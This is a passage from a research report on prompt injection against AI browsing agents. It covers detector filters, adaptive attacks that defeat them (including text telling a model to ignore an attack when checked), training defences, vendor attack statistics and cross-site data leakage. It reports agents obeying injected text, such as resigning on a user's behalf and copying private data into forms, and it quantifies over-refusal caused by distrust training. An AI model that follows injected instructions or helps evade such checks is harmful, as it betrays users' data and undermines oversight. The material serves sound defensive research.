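Checking a page in several formats catches more attacks. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS caught 73.70% of attacks in its best single text format and 87.68% when a flag in any of the three text formats counted as a detection. However, each extra check takes time and may raise a false alarm. Screenshots are harder for some detectors. GPT-5.4 nano's F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct, was 78.43 on its best text format and 37.53 on screenshots. A separate version of BrowseSafe-Guard trained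 on images scored 93.32, with false alarms on 6.08% of clean pages. The original BrowseSafe does not check images.

These detection rates are probably higher than a filter would achieve against all attacks on the web, because the test included only injections that language models had already recognised. One of those models, GPT-5.5, was also one of the detectors tested. The false-alarm rates may also be higher than they would be in ordinary browsing, because every clean page in the test is a copy of one that had contained an injection.

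BrowseSafe++ provides less evidence about language and date. English appears in 34,457 of the 38,675 injections. In 24.4% of the pairs, the injection and the page share no language, most often because the command is in English and the page is not. Chen and colleagues don't report detection rates by language, so the earlier figure of 76.0% is the best available indication that injections in other languages are harder to detect.

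They also recorded when each live injection appeared but did not test whether detectors do worse on later ones. There is reason to expect that they would. By the end of 2025, they had seen 481 combinations of attack type, position on the page and goal, and another 133 had appeared by late September 2026. In the earlier study, a version of BrowseSafe trained without certain positions had an F1 score of 0.788 on attacks in those positions, compared with 0.905 for the standard version. BrowseSafe did much better on unfamiliar websites, scoring 0.935.

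### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose, hypothetically, that agents read one million pages, of which 100 are malicious, and that a filter detects 95% of attacks and raises false alarms on 1% of harmless pages. The filter would flag 95 malicious pages and 9,999 harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
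| Malicious pages | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless pages | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms (0.94%) are genuine. Catching the five missed attacks would barely change that share. For half the alarms to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one page in 10,500, far below any rate in the BrowseSafe++ tests.

The proportion of malicious pages is unknown. Khodayari and colleagues' figure of about eight pages per million includes many harmless injections but leaves out attacks that used other wording. An agent may also encounter more attacks than a random sample of the web would suggest, because attackers can send them straight to an inbox.

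False alarms interrupt the user's legitimate work. If an agent read 50 harmless pages for one task and each had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the task would be interrupted about 40% of the time. In Chen and colleagues' test of an agent running on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, adding BrowseSafe-Guard reduced the share of legitimate tasks it completed from 97.85% to 91.21%. A developer can avoid such interruptions by raising the filter's threshold, but then more attacks get through. If the agent instead asks the user about each alarm, a user who sees a hundred false warnings for every real one will probably stop reading them.

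### Attackers who adapt to the filter

All these detection rates were measured on fixed attacks. An attacker who fails can change the text and try again, so a filter's score on old attacks may poorly predict how well it stops new ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attacks revised in this way after failing. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

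Four of the defences were filters: Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. Three relied on special prompts, three on additional training, and the other two on a test supposedly hidden from the attacker. The original evaluations reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences.

The attacks all followed the same general loop, in which the attacker proposes several texts, tries them on the protected system, scores the results, and uses the best texts to write the next batch. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop with four methods, chosen to suit each defence: mathematical optimisation of individual tokens, reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrote the candidates, and human testers. The attacks got past most of the defences in more than 90% of cases.

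The evolutionary search against the filters covered 80 AgentDojo scenarios, with up to 800 queries for each. The table shows the results for an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fixed attack is a standard template from AgentDojo, and the last column counts only the scenarios in which the search succeeded.

| Filter | Legitimate tasks completed | Success of fixed attack | Success of adaptive attack | Median queries to first success |
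|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.23% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| PromptGuard | 72.16% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 58.76% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39.18% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39.18% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

PIGuard stopped the fixed attack completely, but the adaptive attack still succeeded in 71% of scenarios. PIGuard also cut the number of legitimate tasks the agent completed by almost half. Many of the successful attack texts contained no obvious threat or attempt to override the user. One stated that a company policy required deleting a tracking file whenever someone rescheduled a meeting.

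MELON, one of the hidden tests, is meant to account for the way a page's meaning depends on the user's task. It runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool calls in both runs, MELON attributes them to the outside text. Once the attacker knew how MELON worked, the search beat it in 95% of scenarios with Llama-3.3-70B by writing text that told the model to ignore the attack when summarising.

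People did even better than the automated search. Nasr and colleagues held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, and the participants beat every challenge. In 29 scenarios that both the participants and the search attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, while at least one participant succeeded in each.

The conditions favoured the attackers because the automated search received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which a commercial browser would normally hide. But an attacker can still install the same browser, open a test account and see which texts work before putting one on a public page. eSecurity Planet's *Red-Teaming BrowseSafe Exposes AI Browser Guardrail Gaps* reports that researchers at Lasso got past BrowseSafe in 36% of attempts within hours, using only standard techniques.

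BrowseSafe-Guard, a detector trained on live attacks, did not stop most adaptive ones either. In Chen and colleagues' test with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, it blocked 94.53% of the pages with their original injections. When the attacker had up to 64 attempts to revise each injection, attacks succeeded 84.18% of the time with the filter and 93.55% without it.

### The case for using a filter anyway

Filters can still slow attackers down. In the same test, the attacker needed an average of 16.98 attempts with the filter and 9.73 without it, counting each failure as 64 attempts. The filter helped more against attackers who gave up early, reducing the success rate within eight attempts from 78.91% to 60.35%. It also reduced how often the original, unrevised injections succeeded, from 4.00% to 1.37%, which matters because most injections on live websites are copies of a few templates.

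A separate filter can also catch attacks that the agent's own model recognises but follows anyway. Chen and colleagues had fifteen models carry out tasks on attacked pages and separately classify the same pages. In 74.15% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it also flagged the page in the classification test. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.74% of pages, compared with 1.97% for GPT-5.5. The task prompt told the agents to finish everything without asking for confirmation, so they may have followed more injections than they would in a cautious product.

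BrowseSafe-Guard, a small classifier, costs about $0.18 per thousand pages on a rented processor, while the leading general-purpose models cost between $18.95 and $180.61. Zhang and colleagues recommend using the small model for most pages and sending only borderline cases to a slower one. The borderline cases can also reveal new kinds of attack and be used in the next round of training.

Anthropic uses classifiers in this limited role for Claude's Chrome extension, alongside human testers who keep looking for new attacks. Nasr and colleagues also consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers, and Vardanyan notes that detection makes attacks less likely to succeed but doesn't eliminate any class of attack. Of the 862 attacks that succeeded against the agent with BrowseSafe-Guard, 848 came from pages the filter had let through. Stopping those attacks would require a defence that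 still works after the model has read the attacker's text.

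## Training models to rank the sources of text

When a filter misses a forged command, the model may still refuse to follow it. Developers train for this by exposing models to attacks and rewarding answers that keep to the user's task. According to OpenAI, early prompt injections could be as simple as adding instructions for AI agents to a Wikipedia article, and models that had not seen such attacks in training often obeyed. By March 2026, the company reported that its safety training had stopped most known attempts to make ChatGPT leak information from a conversation.

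### What instruction-hierarchy training rewards

In the 2024 paper *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI created training data based on the order of authority among roles. They used it to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI has long since replaced.

Some of the training examples contained instructions that agreed with one another. The researchers split a request such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into parts and spread them across different roles, and the model had to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. In other examples the instructions conflicted, and the model had to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one.

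Suppose a user asks for a museum's opening hours, and the museum's page also contains an order to email the user's contacts. In the correct training response, the agent gives the hours and sends no email. Wallace and colleagues treated every instruction in a tool result as one the agent should ignore. This made the examples easy to produce but did not allow for instructions the user would want the agent to follow.

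"The Instruction Hierarchy" reports that its training method improved resistance to system message extraction by 63% and to jailbreaks by more than 30%, although the training examples included no jailbreaks.

*IH-Challenge*, a 2026 paper from OpenAI by Chuan Guo and colleagues, made the reward easier to check. In each exercise, a higher-ranked message sets a simple rule, such as answering only "yes" or "no". An attacking model then writes a lower-ranked message that tries to make the trained model break the rule, and a short program checks whether the trained model's response follows it. Training GPT-5 mini this way raised its average score on 16 tests of robustness from 84.1% to 94.1%.

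Both methods reward only the answer, so a model can earn the reward by learning what attacks usually look like, without getting better at reading role tags. The role probes of Ye and colleagues suggest that this is a real danger, since the style of the text outweighed its tags in all four models they examined.

### Marking outside text

A developer who can't retrain a model can still mark outside text more clearly. In 2024, Keegan Hines and colleagues at Microsoft tested three ways of doing this, which they called spotlighting. In the simplest, the developer puts delimiters around the text and tells the model not to obey anything between them. An attacker who learns the delimiters can forge the closing one, so that whatever follows it appears to be outside the marked area.

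Datamarking instead puts a special character between words, so that "open the next page" becomes "open^the^next^page". The system message identifies text marked this way as data. Because the mark runs through the whole passage, the attacker can't escape it by forging an end marker. A third method encodes the text, for example in Base64, which represents it as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The model has to decode the page before using it, and weaker models make mistakes in decoding.

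Hines and colleagues reported that spotlighting cut the success rate of attacks on GPT models from more than 50% to below 2%, with little effect on the user's tasks. The tests used fixed attacks on models that are now obsolete. Nasr and colleagues later tested spotlighting and other defences with adaptive attacks, and most of the defences failed. Google still uses spotlighting as one layer of protection for Gemini in Chrome.

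### Fine-tuning on structured queries and preferences

Marks work better if the model has learned what they mean. StruQ, published in 2024 by Sizhe Chen and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, combines marking with training. Its software separates the instruction from the data with reserved delimiters and deletes any copies of those delimiters from the data.

The researchers then fine-tuned small open models on ordinary examples and on altered ones, with an instruction from an unrelated example added to the data field. They trained the models to respond only to the instruction in the proper field. After this training, handwritten attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time. An automated attack that used the model's internal calculations to choose each token still succeeded 58% of the time on a Llama model, down from 97%.

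StruQ's training shows the model only the right answer. SecAlign, which Chen and colleagues at Berkeley and Meta introduced later in 2024, also shows it the wrong one. Each example has an input *x* that contains an injection, an answer *y*₁ that responds to the user, and an answer *y*₂ that responds to the attacker. For each answer, let

*r*(*y*) = ln [π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*)],

where π is the probability of the answer under the model in training and π₀ is its probability under the original model. So *r* measures how much training has raised the chance of that answer. The model's penalty is

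ln(1 + e^(−β[*r*(*y*₁) − *r*(*y*₂)])),

where β is a positive constant. The penalty falls as the model becomes more likely to serve the user and less likely to serve the attacker. Chen and colleagues reported success rates below 10% even for attacks much more sophisticated than those in the training data.

In 2025, Meta SecAlign applied a refined version of the method to Llama models with up to 70 billion parameters. Attacks found by Nasr and colleagues' adaptive search succeeded against it in over 90% of AgentDojo scenarios. The training had made the models less likely to obey the attacks it covered, but a determined attacker could still find text that worked.

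### Representing instructions and data differently

A standard model initially represents a word on a web page with the same list of numbers as that word in a user's request, so it has to infer the word's role from the surrounding tokens. Several researchers have tried changing the model so that each token's representation includes its role.

Instructional Segment Embedding, which Tong Wu and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds a learned list of numbers representing a token's role to the list that already represents the token. ASIDE, which Egor Zverev and colleagues published in 2025, treats each data token's list as pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, turning (*a*, *b*) into (−*b*, *a*). The model learns to process the rotated form during fine-tuning, so the word keeps its meaning, but its list points in a different direction from that of the same word in an instruction.

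The browser's software applies the rotation, so an attacker can't undo it by writing different words. A forged role tag on a web page would be rotated along with the rest of the page. Zverev and colleagues found that ASIDE made models better at separating instructions from data without reducing their general ability. They also found that it made models more resistant to injections, even without training on attacks.

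The role signal may still fade as the model processes the text, so in 2025 Sanjay Kariyappa and Edward Suh proposed adding it at every layer instead of only at the input. This cut the success rate of attacks guided by the model's internals by a factor of 1.6 to 9.2 compared with earlier ways of signalling roles.

These experiments used open models much smaller than those in commercial browsers, and only a company that trains its own model can adopt the methods. Even a model that perfectly separated data from instructions could still be misled by a false statement in the data, such as the invented approval in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's refund email.

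### OpenAI's automated attacker

All such training needs example attacks, and a fixed collection soon goes out of date. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) described a language model that the company had trained to invent new attacks.

While reasoning about an attack, the attacking model drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator. The simulator exposes a copy of the browsing agent to the injection, then returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacking model uses this record to revise the injection, and repeats the process several times before submitting a final version. OpenAI trains the attacking model with reinforcement learning, which makes it more likely to reuse strategies that led to successful attacks.

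The detailed record matters because a harmful task can take tens or even hundreds of steps, and the word "failed" alone would not show which step went wrong. The record also gives OpenAI an advantage over outsiders, who can't see the agent's full reasoning.

In one attack that the system found, a malicious email told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email, followed the forged instruction and resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI reports that the attacking model also found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human testing or in outside reports.

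OpenAI then trains new versions of the agent against the best attacks, prioritizing those that still work, to teach it to ignore the injected instructions and do what the user wanted. OpenAI had already released a version trained this way to all Atlas users when it published the post. It also used the attack records to improve its monitoring and the safety instructions in the agent's context, and it can add techniques it sees real attackers using to this process.

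An attacking model is a better source of training data than a static list because its attacks change as the agent improves, but the data covers only the attacks the model finds. OpenAI published no success rates from before and after the update. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks*, the updated agent detected the resignation attack and alerted the user, but a spokesperson declined to say whether successful injections had measurably fallen.

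OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, "is unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and that it aims to make attacks harder and more expensive. In March 2026, it added that it expects a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a person would, but that using such a model will not always be feasible or affordable.

### Success rates that vendors publish

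Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures for browsers. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, describes a test with 110 web environments that the model had not seen in training. Anthropic built the attacks by testing them on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to the newer one. It allowed ten attempts in each environment, and a program checked whether the attack had worked.

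Without safeguards, 2.64% of attempts succeeded. None did with "auto mode", which combines a check on incoming tool results with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. The 2.64% rate is therefore closer to what training alone achieved. Anthropic ran the test in Claude Cowork, where the check on incoming text is always on, so users never run the model without safeguards.

Comparable public figures for OpenAI's and Google's browsers are hard to find. For Google, the closest substitute is a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, which covers coding, tool use and control of a computer through its screen. It consists of 1,804 attacks submitted in public competitions that worked against several models. The table shows the conditions of three separate tests, with two rows for each. Figures from different tests can't be compared.

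| Model and test | Attempts | Did the attacker adapt to the model? | Safeguards against injection | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, browser, 2025 | 100 per environment | Yes | Off | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, browser, 2025 | 100 per environment | Yes | On | 1.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, browser, 2026 | 10 per environment | No | Off | 2.64% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, browser, 2026 | 10 per environment | No | On | 0% |
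| Claude Fable 5.1, Gray Swan, 2026 | 15 | No | Off | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, Gray Swan, 2026 | 15 | No | Whatever Google's public service includes | 9.2% |

Anthropic published the Opus 4.5 figures when it launched an improved Chrome extension. In that testing, the attacker tried and combined many known techniques. The Gray Swan rate is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. Most models from other companies had rates between 24% and 53%.

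Anthropic has since released Claude Opus 5.5. Its *System Card* (2026), published on 22 September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test. In the browser test above, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 2.09% of attempts without safeguards and in none with them. The rates for Fable 5.1 may not apply to Fable 5.2, which replaced it on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

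### Why a low rate can mislead

An attacker rarely has to stop after one attempt. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts will work is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The attacker can also send the same email to many people. If 1,000 agents read it and each has a 1% chance of following its instructions, the attacker can expect about ten victims.

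Real attempts are not independent, because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. VentureBeat reports that a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 worked 17.8% of the time when the model controlled a computer through its screen without safeguards. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would have reached 98% after 20 tries. It reached 78.6% after 200 tries without safeguards, and 57.1% with them.

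The browser test of Fable 5.1 shows the same clustering. It made ten attempts in each of 110 environments. If each attempt had an independent 2.64% chance of success, about 26 environments should have had at least one success, but the 29 successes fell in only ten. This is good news for users whose tasks resemble one of the other hundred environments. But attacks worked 29% of the time in the ten vulnerable ones, and an attacker who finds such a weak spot will keep using it.

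Even if 110 independent trials produce no successes, the true rate could be as high as about 2.7%, because at that rate 110 straight failures would happen about 5% of the time. Counting all 1,100 attempts as independent would lower this upper limit to about 0.27%, but that is too optimistic because the attempts are clustered. Neither limit applies to attacks unlike those in the test.

The Decoder reported in 2026 that Opus 5 "may have solved" browser injection, after attacks failed in all 129 scenarios of an earlier Anthropic test. In the later test, with safeguards off, attacks succeeded against the same model in seven of 110 environments.

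The strength of the attacker can matter even more. Anthropic also tested its models on 40 coding scenarios with an attacking program from Gray Swan. The program succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5 with no safeguards. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer, on more varied attacks, and it succeeded in 90.93% of attempts on the same scenarios. Both programs had practised on the test scenarios, which real attackers usually can't do, so the higher figure is a stress test result and doesn't predict how often real attacks would succeed.

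Independent testing of browser agents also suggests that attacks succeed more often when attackers can adapt them. Anthropic's fixed attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 in two of 110 environments. Chen and colleagues' attackers had up to 64 attempts to revise each injection and succeeded on 30.66% of tasks. The two tests used different tasks and software, so adaptation may not explain the whole gap.

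Which model answers also matters. Fable 5.1 passes some requests to older models when a classifier flags a possibly dangerous topic in cybersecurity or biology. In the browser test, this happened in about 16% of attempts, and those attempts accounted for 21 of the 29 successful attacks. Roughly one in six attempts that went to Opus 4.8 succeeded, compared with fewer than one in a hundred that stayed with Fable 5.1. The attempts that triggered the switch may have been unusual in other ways, but an attacker could have a reason to trigger it on purpose.

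### The cost in refused instructions

Training a model to distrust page text can make it refuse directions the user wants it to follow. Wallace and colleagues found that their model declined some harmless requests that resembled attacks. StruQ and SecAlign teach a model to ignore every instruction in the data field, which suits a program that only translates or summarises. But a browsing agent often needs instructions from that field, such as the directions on a form.

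Guo and colleagues tried to avoid this by designing exercises in which a model could not score well by refusing everything. But there are few measurements of the problem in real browsers. Anthropic's browser results count successful attacks but not the legitimate page instructions that the agent wrongly ignored, so a very cautious agent could look better on this test than it would to its users.

Suppose one task in 10,000 involves an attack, and training lowers the attack's success rate from 5% to 1%. In a million tasks, that prevents four thefts. If the training also makes the agent wrongly refuse a legitimate instruction in 0.5% of tasks, about 5,000 tasks fail, or 1,250 for each theft prevented. That might be a reasonable tradeoff if the thief would have emptied a bank account, since most users can finish a failed task themselves, but it would be a poor one if the thief would have learned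 only what the user had been reading.

The model makes fewer extra refusals if it is cautious only when an action could do serious harm. If 2% of tasks send private data to a new recipient, and the extra refusals occur only in those tasks, there would be 100 extra refusals per million tasks, or 25 per theft prevented. OpenAI already asks for this kind of judgement in the rules for its models. But the model has to identify which actions would expose private data, and in the fake CAPTCHA attack Comet's agent accepted an instruction to copy a page without recognising it as the user's inbox.

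## How the agent carries private data from one site to another

If neither a filter nor the model's training stops a forged command, the browser's main barrier between sites, the same-origin policy, does little to contain the damage. The policy restricts scripts, and a browsing agent can move data without running a script.

Suppose a user asks an agent to check a bank balance and then reply to a post on a forum. The browser would stop a script on the forum from reading the bank's page, but the agent doesn't need a script. It opens the bank's page with the user's login, and the page's text is added to its context. The balance is still in the context when the agent reads a forum post with instructions to mention it in the reply, and the agent types it into the reply box. The browser allows this because it has always let users read one site and type into another.

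*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between automated and manual transfers of data between sites. The same-origin policy stops automated transfers, in which a script takes data from another site without the user's involvement. It allows manual ones because a person who copies an address from one tab and pastes it into another has chosen to move the data. An agent's transfers are automated, but the policy doesn't stop them because the agent moves data through the same actions a person would use.

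Hossen relates the problem to the confused deputy, an old problem in computer security in which a program gets its authority from one party but lets another choose what to use it on. In the original example, a compiler had permission to write to a billing file and also let users name their output file, so a user who entered the billing file's name could make the compiler overwrite it. A browsing agent acts with the authority of the user's login, but a web page can choose the target. Cross-site request forgery has the same structure, but its usual defence, which ties each request to the site's own form, doesn't help here because the agent opens and submits the genuine form.

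### How failures of isolation combine

Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (January 2026) breaks such attacks into smaller steps. It divides an AI browser into four zones: the chat context, the outside servers that run the model, the origins the user visits, and the wider internet. It then names four ways the agent's tools can move data between zones when they shouldn't.

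| Name | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| INJECTION | Untrusted text enters the chat context | The agent opens an attacker's page |
| CTX_IN | Private data from a site enters the chat context | The agent reads the user's inbox |
| REV_CTX_IN | Data from the chat context changes the user's logins or history | The agent opens a login link |
| CTX_OUT | Data from the chat context goes out in a request | The agent opens an address that contains the user's name |

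The harm depends on which of these an attacker can combine. With INJECTION alone, Trail of Bits got an agent to claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon. By adding REV_CTX_IN, it got an agent to open a login link while summarising a page. The link silently logged the user in to the attacker's account, where the attacker could see anything the user then entered. INJECTION and CTX_OUT together leaked the contents of the chat.

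Stealing data from another site required INJECTION, CTX_IN and CTX_OUT. The attacker used injected text to make the agent load a page from a service where the user was logged in, find a name on it and open an address containing that name. This worked because the browsers attached the user's cookies to the agent's requests. In a variation, the agent searched for nearby restaurants and reported the city that appeared most often, which revealed the user's approximate location.

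Trail of Bits did not name the products because the vendors declined to coordinate on disclosure. It also gave no success rates, so its demonstrations show that the combinations work in real browsers, but not how reliably.

The firm's main recommendation is to extend the same-origin policy to agents. The browser would list every origin whose content had entered the chat, counting each file as a separate origin. If the list were empty, the agent could make any request. If it contained one origin, the agent could make requests only to that origin. If it contained two or more, the agent could make none, because nobody could tell which origin had influenced the model's output. Web search mixes many sources, so the agent could use it only while the list was empty.

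This rule would have stopped the fake CAPTCHA exploit against Comet. Opening the attacker's page would have put one origin on the list, so the browser would have blocked the redirect to Gmail. If the browser had failed to block it, Gmail would have become the second origin, and the agent could no longer have submitted anything. But the rule would also stop an agent from reading a price at one shop and then opening another shop's page. Trail of Bits lists the rule among the long-term solutions that need more research.

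### What seven browsers let their agents do

Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested how far existing products separate origins. Much of their study concerned iframes, which display one web page inside another and often hold advertisements. The same-origin policy stops a page and an iframe from reading each other's content when they come from different sites.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner built test pages that each named a different animal liked by a fictional Alice, and asked each agent which animals she liked. For example, if an agent was asked about the outer page and included horses in its answer, it had read the frame inside that page, which named horses. They repeated failed requests at least three times in new chats.

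| Agent | Read a frame from another site | Read another site's tab | Read a masked password field | Typed text on a page's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, agent mode | Yes | No | Yes, if logged in | Yes |
| Atlas, ordinary mode | No | Through chat memory | No | With permission |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Gemini in Chrome | Yes | With permission | No | No |
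| Comet | Yes | No | No | No |
| Copilot in Edge | No | Yes | No | No |
| Leo in Brave | No | With permission | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

A "no" may reflect either a technical limit or a refusal by the model, and the tests did not always show which. The difference matters because a better-written injection might overcome a refusal. Firefox clearly had a technical limit, because when the user clicked a button to summarise a page, the browser sent the model the text of the outer page but nothing from its frames.

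Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated a complete theft on ChatGPT Atlas in agent mode. The attacker's page contained a text box and a frame from another site. It also contained instructions to include the frame's content in any summary and enter the summary in the box. When the user asked for a summary, the agent followed these instructions, and the page automatically submitted the text.

The attack also worked in the opposite direction, with a framed page stealing from the page around it. That version is more worrying in practice because an email site that shows advertisements may put an attacker's frame next to the user's messages. Stealing from a framed page is harder, since many sites with private information refuse to appear inside another site's frame, and browsers often withhold login cookies from framed pages.

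Gemini, Claude and Comet could also read frames from other sites and type into pages, so the attack failed only because the models refused to follow the injected text. The researchers tried only a simple injection. Zenity got Claude in Chrome to follow instructions in an email, so Claude's refusal in this test doesn't show that it was safe.

An agent that can't read other tabs may still carry data between sites in its memory. Comet failed to read another site's tab when tested, but near the end of the experiments it correctly listed seven animals from past chats and earlier pages. Memory can also carry false information. Roesner and Kohlbrenner suggest that an agent might summarise a phishing page that lists a fake phone number for the user's bank, then give that number weeks later when the user asks how to reach the bank. They saw agents mix up the sources of remembered text but did not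 test this scenario.

Brave, Google and Microsoft responded constructively to the findings. OpenAI declined the report because it didn't include a prompt injection attack from start to finish. According to the University of Washington, where the two researchers work, Perplexity also declined it, and Anthropic and Firefox did not reply.

### How often agents leak data between sites

Roesner and Kohlbrenner wanted to know what agents could do, so they did not measure how often an attack would work. Wang and colleagues published a benchmark to measure this, SOPBench, in June 2026. It pairs ten kinds of private source page with five kinds of destination. The sources are online shops, banks, airlines, email, calendars, messages, human resources portals, documents, health insurers and pharmacies. The destinations are X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms. Most of the pages are imitations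 generated with GPT-5.4, so the researchers could avoid using anyone's real data.

In each run, the user first gives the agent a task that involves private information on a source page. The user then moves to a destination page and asks for something harmless, such as a reply to a post. The attacker uses text on the destination page to tell the agent to include specific details from the earlier task. Wang and colleagues counted a leak only if the agent wrote those exact details into the page, so partial or reworded leaks did not count.

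The attack is easier here than in the Comet exploits because the private information is already in the agent's history. The rates therefore measure how often an agent passes on what it has just read, not whether an attacker could first make it fetch the data.

The researchers tested two older research agents, VisualWebArena and SeeAct, the open-source browser BrowserOS, and two commercial products, Comet and Atlas. They wrote one set of injections by hand to resemble normal page content. For the open-source systems, they also used an automated search in which one language model generated injections and another scored how well each had worked in a full run and explained why it had succeeded or failed. The search then used the best attempts to write new ones.

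The table gives some of the leak rates for BrowserOS running on GPT-5.4, in per cent.

| Source page | To Reddit, hand-written | To Reddit, optimised | To Google Forms, hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| HR portal | 3 | 49 | 81 |
| Pharmacy | 5 | 31 | 100 |
| Health insurer | 7 | 53 | 100 |
| Airline | 11 | 43 | 100 |
| Online shop | 42 | 54 | 100 |

The same browser and model leaked HR data in 3% of runs on Reddit and 81% on Google Forms. Wang and colleagues don't explain the difference. One likely reason is that people use forms to collect personal details, so entering such details looks like part of the task. The attacker also writes the whole form, while on Reddit they control only a post or a comment.

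The 3% rate also depends heavily on the injection and the model. It rose to 49% with an optimised injection, and to 48% with the original hand-written injections when BrowserOS ran on OpenAI's older o3 model. The BrowserOS system message already included a warning about prompt injection.

Wang and colleagues had to operate Comet and Atlas by hand, so they ran each combination of source and destination only three times. A combination with a true leak rate of only 37% would still leak in all three runs about 5% of the time, so the individual results are nearly useless for comparison. The totals are more informative. Atlas leaked data in 99 of 150 runs, and Comet leaked data in 92 of 150 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 100 of 150 with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

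Private data can also leak without an attacker. In a separate test, the researchers put a private page in a frame on a destination page and had the user ask BrowserOS to write a summary of the whole page in a text box. The agent copied private data from the frame into the outer page every time. It was arguably following instructions, since the user had asked for everything on the page. Few private sites allow such framing. The researchers saw no leaks when the agent visited the two pages one after the other and neither contained an injection.

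### SOPGuard: checking origins before the agent writes

Wang and colleagues also built a defence, SOPGuard, and added it to BrowserOS. It works in four steps:

1. When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard saves the text in a separate database and labels it with the page's origin.
2. When the agent produces something new, such as a summary or an average, SOPGuard asks the model which saved items it used. The new text receives all their labels. If *J* is the set of items used and *O_j* is the set of labels on item *j*, the new text's labels are the union of *O_j* over every *j* in *J*.
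3. Before the agent writes text into a page, SOPGuard finds the text's labels and compares them with that page's origin.
4. If any label differs from the page's origin, SOPGuard pauses the action, shows the user the origins involved and asks whether to approve it.

In the example of the bank and the forum, the balance would carry the bank's label. SOPGuard would detect that the label didn't match the forum's origin and prompt the user before the agent typed anything.

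Asking the model which items it used for each new piece of text avoids most of the false alarms that would occur if the text got the labels of every page the agent had visited. Under that simpler rule, everything the agent wrote elsewhere after one visit to a bank would set off a warning. The method depends on the model answering correctly, so Wang and colleagues compared the model's labels with labels assigned by people. They divided the number of labels found in both sets by the number found in at least one, so a perfect match scores 1. GPT-5.4 and o3 averaged at least 0.955 with up to ten origins in the history, while the smaller GPT-5.4-mini did somewhat worse.

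With SOPGuard, BrowserOS had no violations on SOPBench, with or without an attacker. It completed about as many legitimate tasks as before on four sets of tests and took 2.07–5.79% longer. There were no violations partly because Wang and colleagues don't count transfers that the user approves. The protection therefore depends on the user's answers, and people who see many warnings tend to approve them without reading.

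SOPGuard also relies on the model to identify which items a piece of text came from, and the model may have just read the attacker's page. Wang and colleagues tried injections that also told the model to name the current page as the only source. Hand-written versions hardly increased the number of violations, and optimised ones increased it slightly but needed many more attempts. One reason the injections had little effect is that SOPGuard doesn't query the model when the text matches an item already in the database. An attacker might avoid such a match by having the agent reword or encode the data, and the researchers accept that stronger attacks may exist.

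### Harm within one site

A rule based on origins does not stop private data from moving from a private page to a public one on the same site. Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SPIDES*, tested SOPGuard on an imitation social network. A direct message told the agent to copy the user's private recovery email address into their public profile. The address and the profile were on the same origin, so SOPGuard did not prompt for approval, and the attack succeeded in all 25 runs.

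Many popular sites allow similar attacks because they show text from strangers alongside the user's own data. *Prismata* (Villa et al., 2026) describes a shopping site where a malicious product review tells the agent to post the user's credit card details in a reply. Trail of Bits used a direct message on Instagram to make an agent collect contact names or parts of other messages. The agent could send these to the attacker in the same Instagram chat. The firm's proposed rule would allow this because only one origin would be on the list.

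The ordinary same-origin policy has the same limit, since it doesn't protect a site's data from cross-site scripting on that site. Website operators deal with this by preventing visitors' posts from running as code, but they have no equally reliable way to prevent a language model from following instructions in a post.

### Legitimate tasks that cross sites

An origin rule also interferes with much of what people want from an agent, such as comparing shops or copying an event into a calendar. In another test by Zverev and colleagues, the user asked the agent to check a discount on a speaker against the regular price on a shopping search engine. The agent had to carry the product's name from one site to the other. SOPGuard asked for approval in all 25 runs, although the name wasn't secret.

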